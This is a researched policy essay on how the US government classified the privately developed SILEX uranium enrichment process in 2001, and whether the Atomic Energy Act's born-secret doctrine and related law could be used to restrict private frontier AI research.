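# The US classification of SILEX laser enrichment as a precedent for restricting private frontier AI research

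## What lets the US government classify information that a private company created?

SILEX (Separation of Isotopes by Laser Excitation) is a method of enriching uranium that Silex Systems, a private company in Sydney, invented in the 1990s. In June 2001 the US Department of Energy classified parts of it, although the company had not been working under a US government contract. The case bears on whether a government could make a private AI laboratory's research secret, because officials used such a power on a company's own invention.

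Frontier AI research is the work that produces the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Last year's frontier model may be ordinary today. Private companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do much of this work for themselves. An official who wanted to classify it would face the same problem as the Department of Energy in 2001, when the government did not own the information it wanted to classify.

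Less than one percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain a chain reaction, and enrichment raises that share. Most power reactors need a few percent and weapons need far more, but the same technology can produce both. A compact, efficient method worries governments because a small plant that draws little power is easier to hide. *DOE Classifies Privately Held Info* (Secrecy News, 2001), by the secrecy researcher Steven Aftergood, describes SILEX as reputedly cheaper than the older methods of gaseous diffusion and the gas centrifuge. Officials justified protecting its details by saying that it could help make weapons material as well as reactor fuel.

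### Two systems of secrecy

Most US government secrets, such as military plans and intelligence reports, now fall under Executive Order 13526, a directive from the president to the executive branch. Under the order, information becomes national security information only after an official decides that it needs protection. Officials can classify only information that is "owned by, produced by or for, or is under the control ..." the government, as Secrecy News quoted the rule. The government may therefore classify the results of a company's defense contract, but the order doesn't cover research that a company does on its own for its own purposes.

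Quist's *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, part of a history of US security classification, describes how the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ran into this limit in the late 1970s. The commission, which licenses civilian reactors, wanted to protect information about how its licensees guarded their plants against sabotage. It could classify government programs under the executive order then in force, but the licensees' security programs were not government programs. The commission had to ask Congress for a new power, which Congress added to the Atomic Energy Act in 1980.

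The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 is the basis of the other system, and it contains no ownership test. Its secret category, Restricted Data, takes in "all data" on three subjects:

- the "design, manufacture, or utilization of atomic weapons"
- "the production of special nuclear material"
- "the use of special nuclear material in the production of energy"

Restricted Data excludes data that officials have declassified or moved to another category. Special nuclear material includes plutonium and enriched uranium, so a new enrichment process falls under the second subject whoever invents it. Aftergood gave the example of a citizen who thinks up a weapon design and scribbles it on a napkin; the government could, hypothetically, claim a lawful right to the napkin. The Act does not forbid anyone to create Restricted Data, as Quist explains, but it forbids passing the data to unauthorized people. An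 inventor without a security clearance could lose the right to possess the details of their own invention.

### Born secret

Under the executive order, information is unclassified until an official classifies it. But information that fits the definition of Restricted Data is restricted from the moment it exists, without anyone's decision, and on a strict reading the government's only power is to release it. This doctrine is known as "born secret" or "born classified." Neither phrase comes from the statute, which does not even call Restricted Data "classified." Congress provided for its declassification, which implies that it is classified from the start. Donald Woodbridge, a former classification officer for a Department of Energy contractor, remarked that the words give his profession "unanswerable authority."

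The doctrine goes back to the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. Senator Brien McMahon's first draft would have restricted only "related technical information" and left basic nuclear science free. Legislators found it hard to separate the two, and news in early 1946 of Soviet espionage strengthened the case for control. The final act restricted nearly all atomic energy information.

Congress replaced that law in 1954, largely so that American industry could build power reactors and the United States could share civilian technology with friendly countries. The new Act kept information born secret and slightly widened the definition to cover the design of weapons as well as their manufacture and use. The larger change was a looser test for releasing information. Under the 1946 Act, the Atomic Energy Commission, the agency then in charge, could release data only if this could be done without "adversely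 affecting the common defense and security." The 1954 Act allows publication if it would not pose an "undue risk," which leaves room to accept a small danger for a large benefit. Congress also ordered the commission to review Restricted Data continuously, and added industrial progress and public understanding to the reasons for sharing information.

Much nuclear information was no longer secret by 1997. The Department of Energy's *Information Classification* (1997), a proposed regulation, listed only five broad areas of nuclear technology that still held secrets of this kind. One was isotope separation, which includes enrichment. The department also proposed to judge new information against published criteria, a procedure it said "de-emphasizes, but does not abolish" the born-secret concept. It said that abolishing the concept would require an amendment to the Act.

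*Determining if Information is RD, FRD, or TFNI*, in the government's online edition of federal regulations (the eCFR), lists the present criteria. The department's Director of the Office of Classification weighs, among other things, whether knowledgeable observers already have the information, whether it would significantly help an adversary make weapons material, and how publication would affect public discussion and economic growth. The director may not classify information if there is significant doubt about the need for secrecy, and no one may classify it to restrain competition or spare an organization embarrassment. The director presumes that details of the critical steps in producing nuclear material are Restricted Data, but that general descriptions of the same processes are not. Mathematics, basic science, and most information on civilian power reactors and their fuel are also presumed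 unclassified, though the regulation expressly excludes enrichment technology from the reactor exemption.

Quist doubts that this procedure fits the statute. If the law itself makes data Restricted Data, an official can recognize that the data meet the definition but cannot choose whether to classify them. On this strict view, a new enrichment process is secret as soon as its inventor writes it down, even if the government has not heard of it. The department's procedure makes secrecy look more like a decision, but under the definitions in the eCFR's *Nuclear Classification and Declassification*, new information that meets the statutory definition is presumed secret until the director rules.

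### The rule on privately generated information

Under Department of Energy rules, only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary may classify Restricted Data that people create outside government and without a government contract. Neither may delegate the decision, which must be in writing. The department must then publish a notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The notice need not reveal any details of the decision, and it must protect both national security and the interests of the private party.

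Public interest groups had criticized the idea of privately generated Restricted Data, and Secrecy News presents the rule as the department's response. The rule was also part of a wider openness program under Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary, who proposed it in January 1997. It kept the power to classify privately generated information, but transferred that power from career classification officials to two political appointees and ensured that the public would at least learn of its use.

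Aftergood and Quist both date the rule to 1998, probably because it took effect that year. The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), a later revision of the same regulations, gives 31 December 1997 as the original final rule's publication date, which is the better date for its adoption.

The rule was originally section 1045.21 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The old wording, preserved in the Code's *No comment policy* (2013), required the Secretary or Deputy Secretary to decide "personally and in writing." The 2018 revision, in force since January 2019, moved the rule to section 1045.90 and, according to the department, reworded it for clarity. The revision dropped the word "personally" but kept the ban on delegation, so the change makes little difference. The new text also states outright that the notice need not give details, which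 the old text only implied.

The 2018 revision also removed the original scheme's provision for an advisory panel of outside experts, whose parent board had been abolished in 2006. The department had expected the panel to vouch for decisions whose full reasons had to stay secret. The revision also dropped an annual report on classification decisions, which the department said had drawn one request in two decades. Anyone may still propose that information be declassified, and people with authorized access may challenge its classification status.

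The regulations are ambiguous about work done abroad by a foreign company like Silex. The section that assigns duties to department officials refers to information generated by "persons in the United States." Section 1045.90 and the Act's definition of Restricted Data don't have this limit, but a foreign company working entirely abroad could argue that the narrower wording excludes it.

In July 2026 the online code marked Part 1045, which contains these rules, as changed within the previous two weeks. This was probably because of an amendment that the Department of Energy published and then withdrew. The amendment was part of *Zero-Based Regulating* (2026), which the department issued on 29 May under a presidential order to put expiry dates on energy regulations. The amendment would have added a section 1045.226, under which the whole part would expire on 13 July 2031 unless the department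 extended it. Twenty-one other parts would have expired after only one year, but the Secretary judged that rules protecting classified information and nuclear facilities warranted five.

The department withdrew the rule on 9 July after receiving adverse comments, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner's *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* (2026). An identical proposal was still pending then. On 13 July the table of contents in the eCFR's *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* still ended at section 1045.225, and section 1045.90 remained in place in August. Even if Part 1045 did expire, the government would keep its power over private information, because that power comes from the Act, but the duty to send the decision to the Secretary and to tell the public would lapse.

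### The Progressive case

Courts have had little chance to examine the doctrine, because private parties have usually complied. In March 1950 the Atomic Energy Commission asked *Scientific American* to cut passages from an article on the hydrogen bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe. The magazine removed several sentences and destroyed 3,000 copies already printed. In the mid-to-late 1960s the commission asked four companies to stop their private research on centrifuge enrichment, and they did. That episode is closer to SILEX than the magazine cases are, because the companies were developing enrichment technology for themselves. However, they had begun with government permits for access to secret data.

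In 1979 *The Progressive*, a political magazine, planned to publish an article by the freelance writer Howard Morland on "the H-bomb secret." The magazine refused to withhold the article, and the government sued, claiming that it contained Restricted Data. In *United States v. The Progressive*, a federal district court granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that blocked publication while the case went on. This was a prior restraint, a ban on speech before publication, which US courts presume unconstitutional. The magazine appealed, but others published essentially the same information before the appeals court ruled. The government then dropped its suit, and the injunction ended.

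Quist counts this as the only lawsuit the government has brought over Restricted Data against a private party that would not comply. The government won, but only a preliminary order from a district court, which does not bind other courts. No appeals court has decided whether Congress may make a private person's own ideas secret from birth. The facts were also about as favorable to the government as they could be, since the case concerned hydrogen bomb design. A judge who accepted an injunction there might not accept one for a technology with large civilian uses.

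### Secrecy orders on patents

Aftergood named one other law under which the government asserts national security control over private information, the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951. (The 1980 provision on reactor security is arguably a third.) Under the 1951 Act, the Patent Office shows defense agencies, including the Department of Energy, patent applications that might bear on national security. If an agency concludes that disclosure would harm national security, the Commissioner of Patents orders the inventor to keep the invention secret and withholds the patent. In peacetime an order lasts up to a year, but the government can renew it repeatedly. An inventor who discloses the invention anyway may forfeit the patent and go to prison for up to two years. Inventors can claim compensation for the damage an order causes.

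These orders can cover any technology, so they apply to a much broader range of subjects than Restricted Data does. But they depend on someone applying for a patent, so the Patent Office has nothing to review if a company keeps its method a trade secret.

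## How was SILEX classified, and what followed?

The Australian Atomic Energy Commission studied centrifuge and laser enrichment at Lucas Heights in Sydney until the Hawke government ended its enrichment research in 1986, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Australia Civilian Nuclear Cooperation* (2011). Silex Systems leased a laboratory at Lucas Heights and started its own laser research in 1990. Two of its scientists, Michael Goldsworthy and Horst Struve, invented the SILEX process, and in 1994 the company showed that it worked on a laboratory scale.

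In 1996 Silex licensed the process to USEC, which ran the enrichment plants that the US government had built during the Cold War. USEC was a government corporation until its sale to investors in 1998. The early partnership was therefore less clearly private than Silex itself, although the Department of Energy later treated the information as privately generated.

The partners needed to exchange technical data between Australia and the United States, and some of the data were likely to count as Restricted Data. The Atomic Energy Act bars the United States from exchanging such data with another country without an agreement for cooperation, as the Department of Energy's *Annual Report on the Restricted Data Program* (2001) explains. The two countries' 1979 nuclear agreement did not cover Restricted Data or "sensitive nuclear technology," a wider class of unpublished information about enrichment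 and similar plants. President Clinton's *Message to the Congress Transmitting the Australia-United States Peaceful Nuclear Technology Transfer Agreement* (1999) gave this gap as the reason for a new agreement covering only SILEX.

### The SILEX Agreement

Andrew Peacock, Australia's ambassador in Washington, and Richard Stratford of the State Department signed the *Agreement for Cooperation Between Australia and the United States of America* on 28 October 1999. It defined Restricted Data in nearly the same words as the US statute and set the conditions under which either country could pass such data to the other. The agreement did not make anything secret, though people often confuse it with the classification of SILEX.

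The signed text of the agreement is dated October 1999. Silex gives May 2000 as the date of signing, but that is more likely to be when the agreement took effect. It could take effect only after the two governments had told each other that their domestic procedures were complete. Clinton sent it to Congress on 3 November 1999 for review periods of 30 and then 60 days of continuous session, which could not have ended before February 2000.

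The secrecy terms required a country receiving data to protect it at least as well as the sender did, and let the sender decide which categories of people could see it. Only people with a security clearance could access Restricted Data, and the receiving country first had to investigate each person's loyalty, integrity and character. An annex required double sealed envelopes for documents and encryption for electronic messages. Each government could visit the other to see how it carried out these rules.

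Neither country could give the other's data to unauthorized people, or send that data outside its own territory, without the other's consent. The agreement also banned any military use of the transferred technology and of the uranium it produced. Clinton told Congress that this would keep SILEX uranium out of American nuclear weapons, naval reactors and tritium production, and that the Department of Energy would ensure that other enrichment methods were available for those needs. The United States had therefore given up military use of SILEX before classifying it on national security grounds.

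Enriching uranium to 20 percent or more required the consent of both governments. Within Australia, the agreement covered only research and development, so Silex could not count on using its invention commercially there. An Australian enrichment plant would need an amendment, which the United States would treat as a new agreement and send through Congress again.

The agreement runs for 30 years, or until about 2030, and either country can end it on a year's notice. The rules on secrecy, retransfer and peaceful use still apply after it ends, for as long as either country holds technology or material they cover. If one country breaks the nonproliferation terms, the other can demand its technology back, but must pay fair market value for it.

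The two governments seem to have already expected classification in 1999. On the day of signing, Peacock and Stratford exchanged notes about information that Australia or its companies had sent to the United States before the agreement took effect. If the governments later determined that any of it was Restricted Data, the agreement would apply to it. By then, Silex had been working with USEC for about three years.

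### The decision of June 2001

On 14 June 2001 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and the Australian government notified USEC and Silex that the Secretary of Energy had declared information about the process to be Restricted Data. The Department of Energy's *Office of Nuclear and National Security Information Weekly Report* (2001), an internal bulletin of its classification staff, records this notification. The department issued its public notice five days later, on 19 June, and published it in the Federal Register (2001) a week after that.

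In a notice of two short paragraphs, the department cited the rule that required it to tell the public, named the two companies, and said that the work began in 1992 and that USEC bought the rights in 1996. It described the secret information only as pertaining to "certain elements of the SILEX process." It did not give the Secretary's reasons or the date of the decision, or mention the Australian government. The notice showed that the Secretary had used the power but did not give readers enough information to judge whether it had been used well.

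The decision went against the general direction of policy, since the Department of Energy was releasing a great deal of other nuclear information at the time. In the same month as the SILEX notice, the department reported that a 1990s review of nuclear secrecy had concluded that much of the technology for producing weapons material was already widely available. The reviewers thought that only a few items still deserved protection, and they gave key features of enrichment technology as an example.

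By 17 July, after a delay caused by printer trouble, the Department of Energy had printed and distributed a joint Australian and American classification guide for SILEX. Officials use such a guide to decide which facts about a program are secret. The staff also restricted access to the guide because it contained proprietary information, so the restrictions protected Silex's trade secrets too. The two governments had probably settled most of the guide before the announcement, because they could hardly have agreed on it in a month.

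A department official told Aftergood that the classification resulted from a "non-adversarial" process and that the owners would not contest it. But in Secrecy News, Aftergood called the decision "a highly unusual infringement on freedom of speech" and noted that critics had attacked the underlying power as unconstitutional.

The objection has little force for Silex itself, which wanted to sell its process rather than publish it, and secrecy would also hinder its competitors. But an engineer who left the project, or an outside physicist who independently worked out the same elements of the process, would face the same restrictions without having agreed to them. Because the owners consented, no court had to consider whether the government could have acted without their consent.

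### How the decision reached a company in Sydney

The US statute bound USEC directly because USEC operated in the United States, while the Australian government bound Silex. Silex and the Congressional Research Service both say that the two governments classified the technology, and the joint guide supports this. Australia already had a suitable law, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation (Safeguards) Act 1987, which requires companies to hold a permit to possess sensitive nuclear technology. Clinton had told Congress in 1999 that Australia's controls on exporting such technology were similar to American ones.

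The SILEX Agreement linked the two national systems, but it applied only to data sent between the two countries. If Silex obtained a result at Lucas Heights and never sent it abroad, only Australian law could keep it secret. If Australia had refused to cooperate, the Secretary of Energy could have barred USEC from disclosing the information and restricted it within the United States, but would have had no practical way to control the laboratory where the process began.

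Silex also had commercial reasons to cooperate. Its partner was American, and a commercial plant in the United States would need a license from the NRC. The agreement was also in force before the department classified SILEX, so the governments could impose secrecy and let the work continue. If classification had come first, USEC could not lawfully have shared its classified results with the Australians, and the joint project might have stopped.

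### Was SILEX the only case?

In 2001 Aftergood wrote that the government had not used this power in more than twenty years, and the Department of Energy's classification staff wrote much the same in their bulletin of 3 July. Both statements allow for an earlier case. Aftergood later made stronger claims. In *A Glimpse of the SILEX Uranium Enrichment Process*, published by the Federation of American Scientists, he called SILEX the only known case of its kind, and in another post he described it as the first and only time officials had used the power.

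Two officials corrected him, and he published the correction through FAS. Andrew Weston-Dawkes, then director of the Department of Energy's Office of Classification, said he knew offhand of at least one other case, involving "an AVLIS-like technology." AVLIS, or atomic vapor laser isotope separation, is another way to enrich uranium with lasers. Bryan Siebert, a former director of the same office, recalled that the government had also considered some of KMS Fusion's work classified. KMS was a private company that tried to produce nuclear fusion with lasers in the early 1970s.

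These examples rest on memory. In the remarks that Aftergood published, Weston-Dawkes gave no company or date for the AVLIS-like case, and Siebert warned that a public account of the KMS affair was "inaccurate in many ways." A 1972 public notice from the Atomic Energy Commission is firmer evidence. The commission instructed "any person" working on isotope separation to notify it once they had demonstrated a process, so that it could advise them on classification. Weston-Dawkes said there was "a long history" of officials approaching private researchers in this way.

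SILEX was therefore not unique, though it was the first case to produce a public notice under the Department of Energy's rule on privately generated information. Aftergood pointed out in his correction that Silex had invented something new, whereas the better-known disputes over nuclear publishing, such as the *Progressive* case, concerned information that the government had already generated and classified.

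The 1972 notice also shows how officials handled born secrecy in practice. The commission asked researchers to report a process only after they had shown that it worked, not as soon as they had written it down. Silex demonstrated its method in 1994, and the Secretary declared parts of it Restricted Data seven years later. In the meantime, the company found an American partner and sent information abroad.

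### LIS Technologies

Another laser enrichment company has been preparing for its technology to be classified. LIS Technologies, founded in 2023 and based in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, is reviving a process called CRISLA that its cofounder Jeff Eerkens had developed decades earlier. In 2025 its president, Jay Yu, told Science Times that once the company showed it could enrich uranium in "practical quantities," the government would classify the technology and take the company's patent out of the public domain. The government could not recall copies that other people had already made.

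The company did not resist. Christo Liebenberg, another cofounder, said that a foreign government might otherwise use the process to make weapons. He was seeking high-level security clearances for technical staff and executives and converting the company's building so that it could hold Restricted Data. In February 2025 the NRC released a record titled *Non-Possessing Facility Security Clearance for Laser Isotope Separation Technologies, Inc.* (2025). This type of clearance lets a company access classified information but not keep it on its own premises.

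A year later, Laser Isotope Separation Technologies asked the NRC, in its *Submittal of the Standard Practice Procedures Plan*, to review its security arrangements for a "closed area" at its demonstration plant. It wanted approval to hold classified material there before the Department of Energy declared its technology Restricted Data. Without prior approval, a company whose work became secret overnight might have nowhere lawful to keep its own papers.

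The department had therefore not classified the process by February 2026. On 17 June the NRC was still asking for more information about the security plan, and Rowley (2026), in *Request for Additional Information Regarding Standard Practice Procedures Plan*, expected the review to finish by the end of August. Since then there has been no public sign of a declaration by the department. A declaration might not lead to a notice like the one for SILEX, because LIS holds a Department of Energy contract under a program to buy low-enriched uranium. If officials decided that the company had done the work under a government contract, the rule on privately generated information would not apply.

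The company has made large plans despite the prospect of secrecy. In January 2026, Tennessee's economic development department (TNECD) announced in *LIS Technologies to Invest More Than $1 Billion in Laser Uranium Enrichment* that LIS would build a commercial plant in Oak Ridge, on the site of a historic government enrichment plant.

### The business after 2001

Silex, which invented the technology, kept ownership of it after classification, but its partners changed. USEC withdrew in 2003 to concentrate on centrifuges. General Electric took a license in 2006, and its joint venture with Hitachi developed the process through a subsidiary, Global Laser Enrichment, which built a test facility in Wilmington, North Carolina. The Congressional Research Service noted in 2011 that Silex had stopped laboratory work on uranium in Australia and was supporting the American project instead.

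In September 2012 the NRC licensed a commercial plant at Wilmington. Aftergood (2012) reported in *Declassification Proceeds Methodically at Energy Department* that arms control advocates, including the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), had argued that SILEX carried unusual proliferation risks. Secrecy limited what these critics could know, but they could still take part in the debate. FAS publicized an unclassified paper about the process by John Lyman, a Los Alamos scientist. In a 2016 article in *Science & Global Security*, the physicist Ryan Snyder used open sources to assess the proliferation risk of laser enrichment.

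GE and Hitachi never built the Wilmington plant. Demand for enriched uranium fell after the Fukushima accident of 2011, when Japan and Germany shut down reactors. The two companies sold their shares in Global Laser Enrichment in 2021. Silex now owns 51 percent of the company, and the Canadian uranium producer Cameco owns 49 percent.

The project has since moved to Paducah, Kentucky, beside a former government enrichment plant. According to Silex's *Global Laser Enrichment*, the venture bought a site of about 700 acres there in November 2024. In August 2025 the NRC accepted its license application for review, and in October the technology passed a large-scale test under plant-like conditions. In September 2026 Cameco agreed to buy everything the planned plant produces. Late that year, the NRC was still reviewing the application and the plant had yet to be built.

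Its first product would be natural-grade uranium, made from depleted uranium left over from decades of government enrichment. Under a 2016 agreement, the Department of Energy, which classified the process, is to sell the venture more than 200,000 metric tons of this material, enough for up to 30 years. Silex is due a royalty of at least 7 percent of the venture's enrichment revenue, in addition to its share as an owner. It received $5 million after the 2025 test and stands to receive another $15 million as the plant is built and opens.

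A quarter of a century after it was classified, SILEX has no commercial plant. Secrecy accounts for some of the burden on the project. NRC's *Global Laser Enrichment LLC Classified Matter Protection Environmental Assessment* describes a test facility that operates under a government security clearance, and the company needed the NRC's approval to end security measures at another of its facilities. Clearance requirements also limit whom the company can hire and work with. But the ban on building a plant in Australia comes from the 1999 agreement and would have applied even if the Secretary had never classified anything.

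The market probably explains more of the delay. LIS's process is a rough comparison, because the government had not classified it. Liebenberg told Science Times that development stopped in 1993, after Russia began selling enriched uranium at less than half the previous price. SILEX's setbacks also followed business decisions and weak demand, and its prospects improved when the market did. Congress banned imports of Russian uranium in 2024, and in January 2026 the Department of Energy awarded $2.7 billion for new enrichment capacity. The money also strengthened SILEX's competitors. General Matter, which plans its own enrichment plant at Paducah, received $900 million, according to the American Nuclear Society's *DOE awards $2.7B for HALEU and LEU enrichment*.

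## Who cites nuclear secrecy as a model for AI, and would US law allow it?

People who discuss nuclear secrecy as a model for AI usually cite the Atomic Energy Act, the born-secret doctrine or the *Progressive* case. They seem to cite SILEX rarely, if at all. This is a little surprising, because they are interested in the government's power over private research, and SILEX is the best-documented use of that power. The case may be obscure because the owners consented, so there is no court ruling to discuss.

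### Proposals to restrict research

The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose researchers think nobody yet knows how to build superintelligent AI safely. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts a treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop the development of superintelligent AI. The treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require supervision of those above 10²². Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in early 2025, took about four times the 10²⁴ limit.

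Limits on computing power weaken over time because better algorithms let developers train an equally capable model with fewer operations. Article VIII of the draft would therefore also restrict research into better training methods for general-purpose AI, ways to train outside monitored facilities, and advances in AI chip design and manufacture. An international body would sort this research into "controlled" work, which governments would monitor, and "prohibited" work, which they would have to prevent. Nobody could fund, teach or publish prohibited research. Work on a specific use, such as medical diagnosis, would stay legal if it did not advance general capabilities.

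Scher and colleagues cite the 1946 Atomic Energy Act and its category of Restricted Data as a precedent. They point out that private parties can create such data, even by accident, and that it is unresolved whether restricting privately created data is constitutional. They also cite export controls, the Invention Secrecy Act and the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists voluntarily agreed to limits on genetic engineering experiments.

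But Article VIII goes further than the Atomic Energy Act because it would require AI companies to stop prohibited research. The Act lets people create Restricted Data, so Silex and its partners could keep developing their process after 2001.

Another draft of the treaty, *Article VIII* from If Anyone Builds It, is broader still. It would restrict any improvement in the efficiency of developing or using frontier models, and all research into kinds of AI other than machine learning. The MIRI report's version covers only research that would "materially advance" toward superintelligence or make the treaty harder to verify.

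*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines whether American courts would accept such restrictions. Mark and Scher call the Atomic Energy Act a "ready precedent" for classifying AI research, though they say they are not specifically endorsing classification as a priority. Scher also co-wrote the treaty draft with three others, so the two works are not independent support for the idea.

### Andreessen's account

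The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen cites the same history as a warning. In July 2024, he and his business partner, Ben Horowitz, endorsed Donald Trump on a podcast and described a conversation with the Biden administration (Fortune, 2024). They said they had argued that regulating AI as a technology might mean banning some kinds of mathematics. Andreessen gave what he called a verbatim account of the reply, which was that the government had made whole areas of physics secret in the nuclear era and could do so again. "We will classify any area of math" that seemed to lead in a bad direction, he recalled being told, "and it will end."

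Andreessen repeated the story to the journalist Bari Weiss in December 2024, in The Free Press' *Marc Andreessen on AI, Tech, Censorship, and Dining with Trump*. In a January 2025 interview that Mind Matters excerpted, he described a more conditional threat, that officials would classify mathematics or AI "if we need to." Horowitz gave a milder version in The Innermost Loop's *A Conversation with Ben Horowitz* (2026). He recalled telling a White House official that restricting AI models amounted to outlawing mathematics. The official replied, "Yes, we can do that," and mentioned nuclear physics in the 1940s.

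In every version, someone compared AI with nuclear physics, but the versions differ on whether the official was threatening to classify AI research or only claiming that the government could. Both witnesses invest in AI start-ups and were campaigning against the administration's AI policy when they first told the story. Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* quotes them as saying they had met the chief of staff, Jeff Zients, and the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, among others, but they did not attribute the remark to either man.

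No official seems to have publicly confirmed or denied this part of Andreessen's account. TechCrunch reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, disputed a different part, the claim that officials wanted only a few companies to build AI. In March 2026 Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, drew attention to a clip of the Weiss interview, according to the advocacy group MRC Free Speech America (2026). Sacks was repeating Andreessen's story and added no independent evidence for it.

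The remark also exaggerates the history. The 1946 Act did restrict nearly all information on atomic energy, but the Department of Energy now presumes that basic science is unclassified. In 2001 it classified only "certain elements" of SILEX. Whatever the official said, the government would have needed a law allowing it to classify AI research.

### Does any existing law cover AI research?

The Atomic Energy Act, which an earlier Secretary of Energy used to classify SILEX, does not allow the Secretary to classify a new way of training a language model. Restricted Data covers only nuclear subjects, so the training method would fall outside it however dangerous the model might be.

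The executive order on classification does not help much either, because it covers only information the government owns or controls. Ben Buchanan, who was President Biden's top AI adviser, told Klein (2025), in *The Government Knows AGI is Coming*, that AI was the first revolutionary technology the Department of Defense had not funded. The department had funded nuclear weapons, the early internet and GPS. Buchanan argued that the government therefore understood AI less well and had less power to shape it. Without that funding, the government also has less power to classify AI.

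Mark and Scher conclude that no agency has standing authority to classify frontier AI research and that Congress would have to grant it. They rely mainly on the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear permission from Congress to decide matters of great economic or political importance. The Supreme Court applied it in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022). The Environmental Protection Agency had read its power to set a "best system of emission reduction" for power plants as covering a shift from coal to other energy sources, but the Court held that Congress had not clearly authorized a change on that scale.

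Private investment in AI passed $100 billion in 2024, so a court would very likely treat control of AI research as a major question. The Supreme Court also ended judicial deference to agencies' readings of unclear statutes in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024). A new law would have to make clear that an agency could restrict research, though it would not have to list every policy the agency might adopt.

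An administration that wanted to act quickly might turn to the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president direct private industry to meet defense needs. President Biden invoked it in his 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked. The Act allows the government to put its own orders ahead of other customers' contracts, punish hoarding of scarce materials, and demand information from companies. Mark and Scher concede that, on a generous reading, officials could use it to make cloud providers report large training runs or favor customers the government had vetted.

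But Congress wrote the Defense Production Act to secure supplies, and secrecy restricts them. The statute might cover a shortage of advanced chips, but it does not cover model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, because anyone who has them can copy them. Nobody challenged Biden's order in court before its revocation, so this reading is untested. Mark and Scher also say that emergency powers might justify restrictions in a true emergency, but they do not work out how far those powers reach.

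### Prior restraint

Congress could create the missing authority, but the new law would still be subject to the First Amendment. Academic research has strong protection as speech, and commercial research probably has some. Mark and Scher expect courts to treat an order against publishing AI research as a classic prior restraint, which is unconstitutional unless publication would cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage.

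That wording comes from a concurring opinion in the 1971 Pentagon Papers case, in which the government tried to stop newspapers from publishing a classified history of the Vietnam War. The government needed a court order to block publication even though the history was already classified, and it lost. Classifying AI research would not by itself keep a newspaper or an outside researcher from publishing it.

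The judge in the *Progressive* case thought hydrogen bomb design met the standard, and the bomb's destructive power was well known. Mark and Scher wrote in September 2025 that AI had caused no comparable destruction, and that no clear precedent lets the government ban speech because of a speculative risk, even a risk of extinction. A court might be more receptive to evidence that a particular method would help people make a biological weapon than to a general argument about losing control of AI.

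The government could instead prosecute people after they disclose a secret. But a public trial can reveal more of the secret, which is one reason officials often discipline leakers internally.

Licensing the release of models would be easier to defend. Courts accept some licensing of speech if the rules are clear, decisions are prompt, applicants can go to court, and the government has to justify a refusal. They may also accept evidence of a less immediate danger. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on teaching conflict resolution to designated terrorist groups without requiring proof that the groups were about to attack the United States.

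### Bernstein and computer code

Much AI research takes the form of software, and *Bernstein v. Department of State* is the best-known case on whether software is speech. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics graduate student, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. The government treated encryption as a munition, so he needed an export license to publish the program or discuss it freely at conferences. He sued, and in 1996 a federal district court ruled that source code is speech and that the licensing system was a prior restraint.

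A panel of the Ninth Circuit appeals court agreed in 1999. Its reasoning applied to source code that scientists use to communicate ideas. The judges expressly left open whether object code, the version that a computer runs, is also protected, though Mark and Scher read the decision as denying it protection. The court then withdrew the opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The government relaxed its encryption rules, and the rehearing never took place. *Bernstein* therefore binds no court, and the Supreme Court has never decided whether software is speech.

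Later courts have generally accepted that code can be expressive but have let the government regulate what the code does. An engineer accused of illegally exporting nuclear reactor simulation software argued that code is speech, but in 2008 a district court in Arizona refused to dismiss the charges.

Mark and Scher apply this distinction to AI. People write training algorithms in readable programming languages, discuss them with colleagues and teach them in graduate courses, so the First Amendment probably protects them. Courts are less likely to treat model weights as speech, because weights may run to trillions of numbers that no one reads or debates and, like object code, they instruct a machine. If this is right, the government would have more freedom to restrict a finished model than to restrict the research behind it. A law modeled on the Atomic Energy Act, which controls knowledge,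 would then face the stronger First Amendment objection.

### When a model produces nuclear secrets

The Atomic Energy Act may already cover some AI output. Zhang and Henderson argue in *AI "Born Secret"?* that a model that gives instructions for building a nuclear weapon could be communicating Restricted Data. This might be true even if the model assembled the instructions from public sources. In the *Progressive* case, the government argued that the danger came from presenting certain concepts together for the first time.

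Zhang and Henderson also mention John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who designed an atomic bomb on paper in 1976 using public information. They say the government classified his work, which would make it an earlier example of secrecy imposed on a private person's ideas.

They distinguish between closed and open models. If a company runs a model on its own servers and can filter the answers, perhaps only the forbidden answers are born secret. If a company publishes the weights, users can remove the filters. If anyone could extract nuclear secrets from the weights, the weights themselves might be Restricted Data as soon as the model learned that information in training. The Attorney General can ask a court to stop a person who "is about to" violate the Act, so the government could try to block the release of such a model.

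Criminal penalties depend on intent to injure the United States or reason to believe that the data would be used to do so. AI companies do not intend this, but they have publicly warned, as Anthropic did in October 2024, that their models might help people make weapons. Zhang and Henderson think prosecutors could use such warnings as evidence that a company had reason to believe its data would be used this way.

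The argument is plausible for weapon designs, but it rests mainly on a preliminary order from one district court, and no court has applied the Act to an AI model. It would seem also to cover unpublished details of uranium enrichment, since they are Restricted Data. The Department of Energy's rule on privately generated information would then presumably require a decision by the Secretary or Deputy Secretary. That procedure suits a single invention like SILEX better than a model that answers millions of questions a day.

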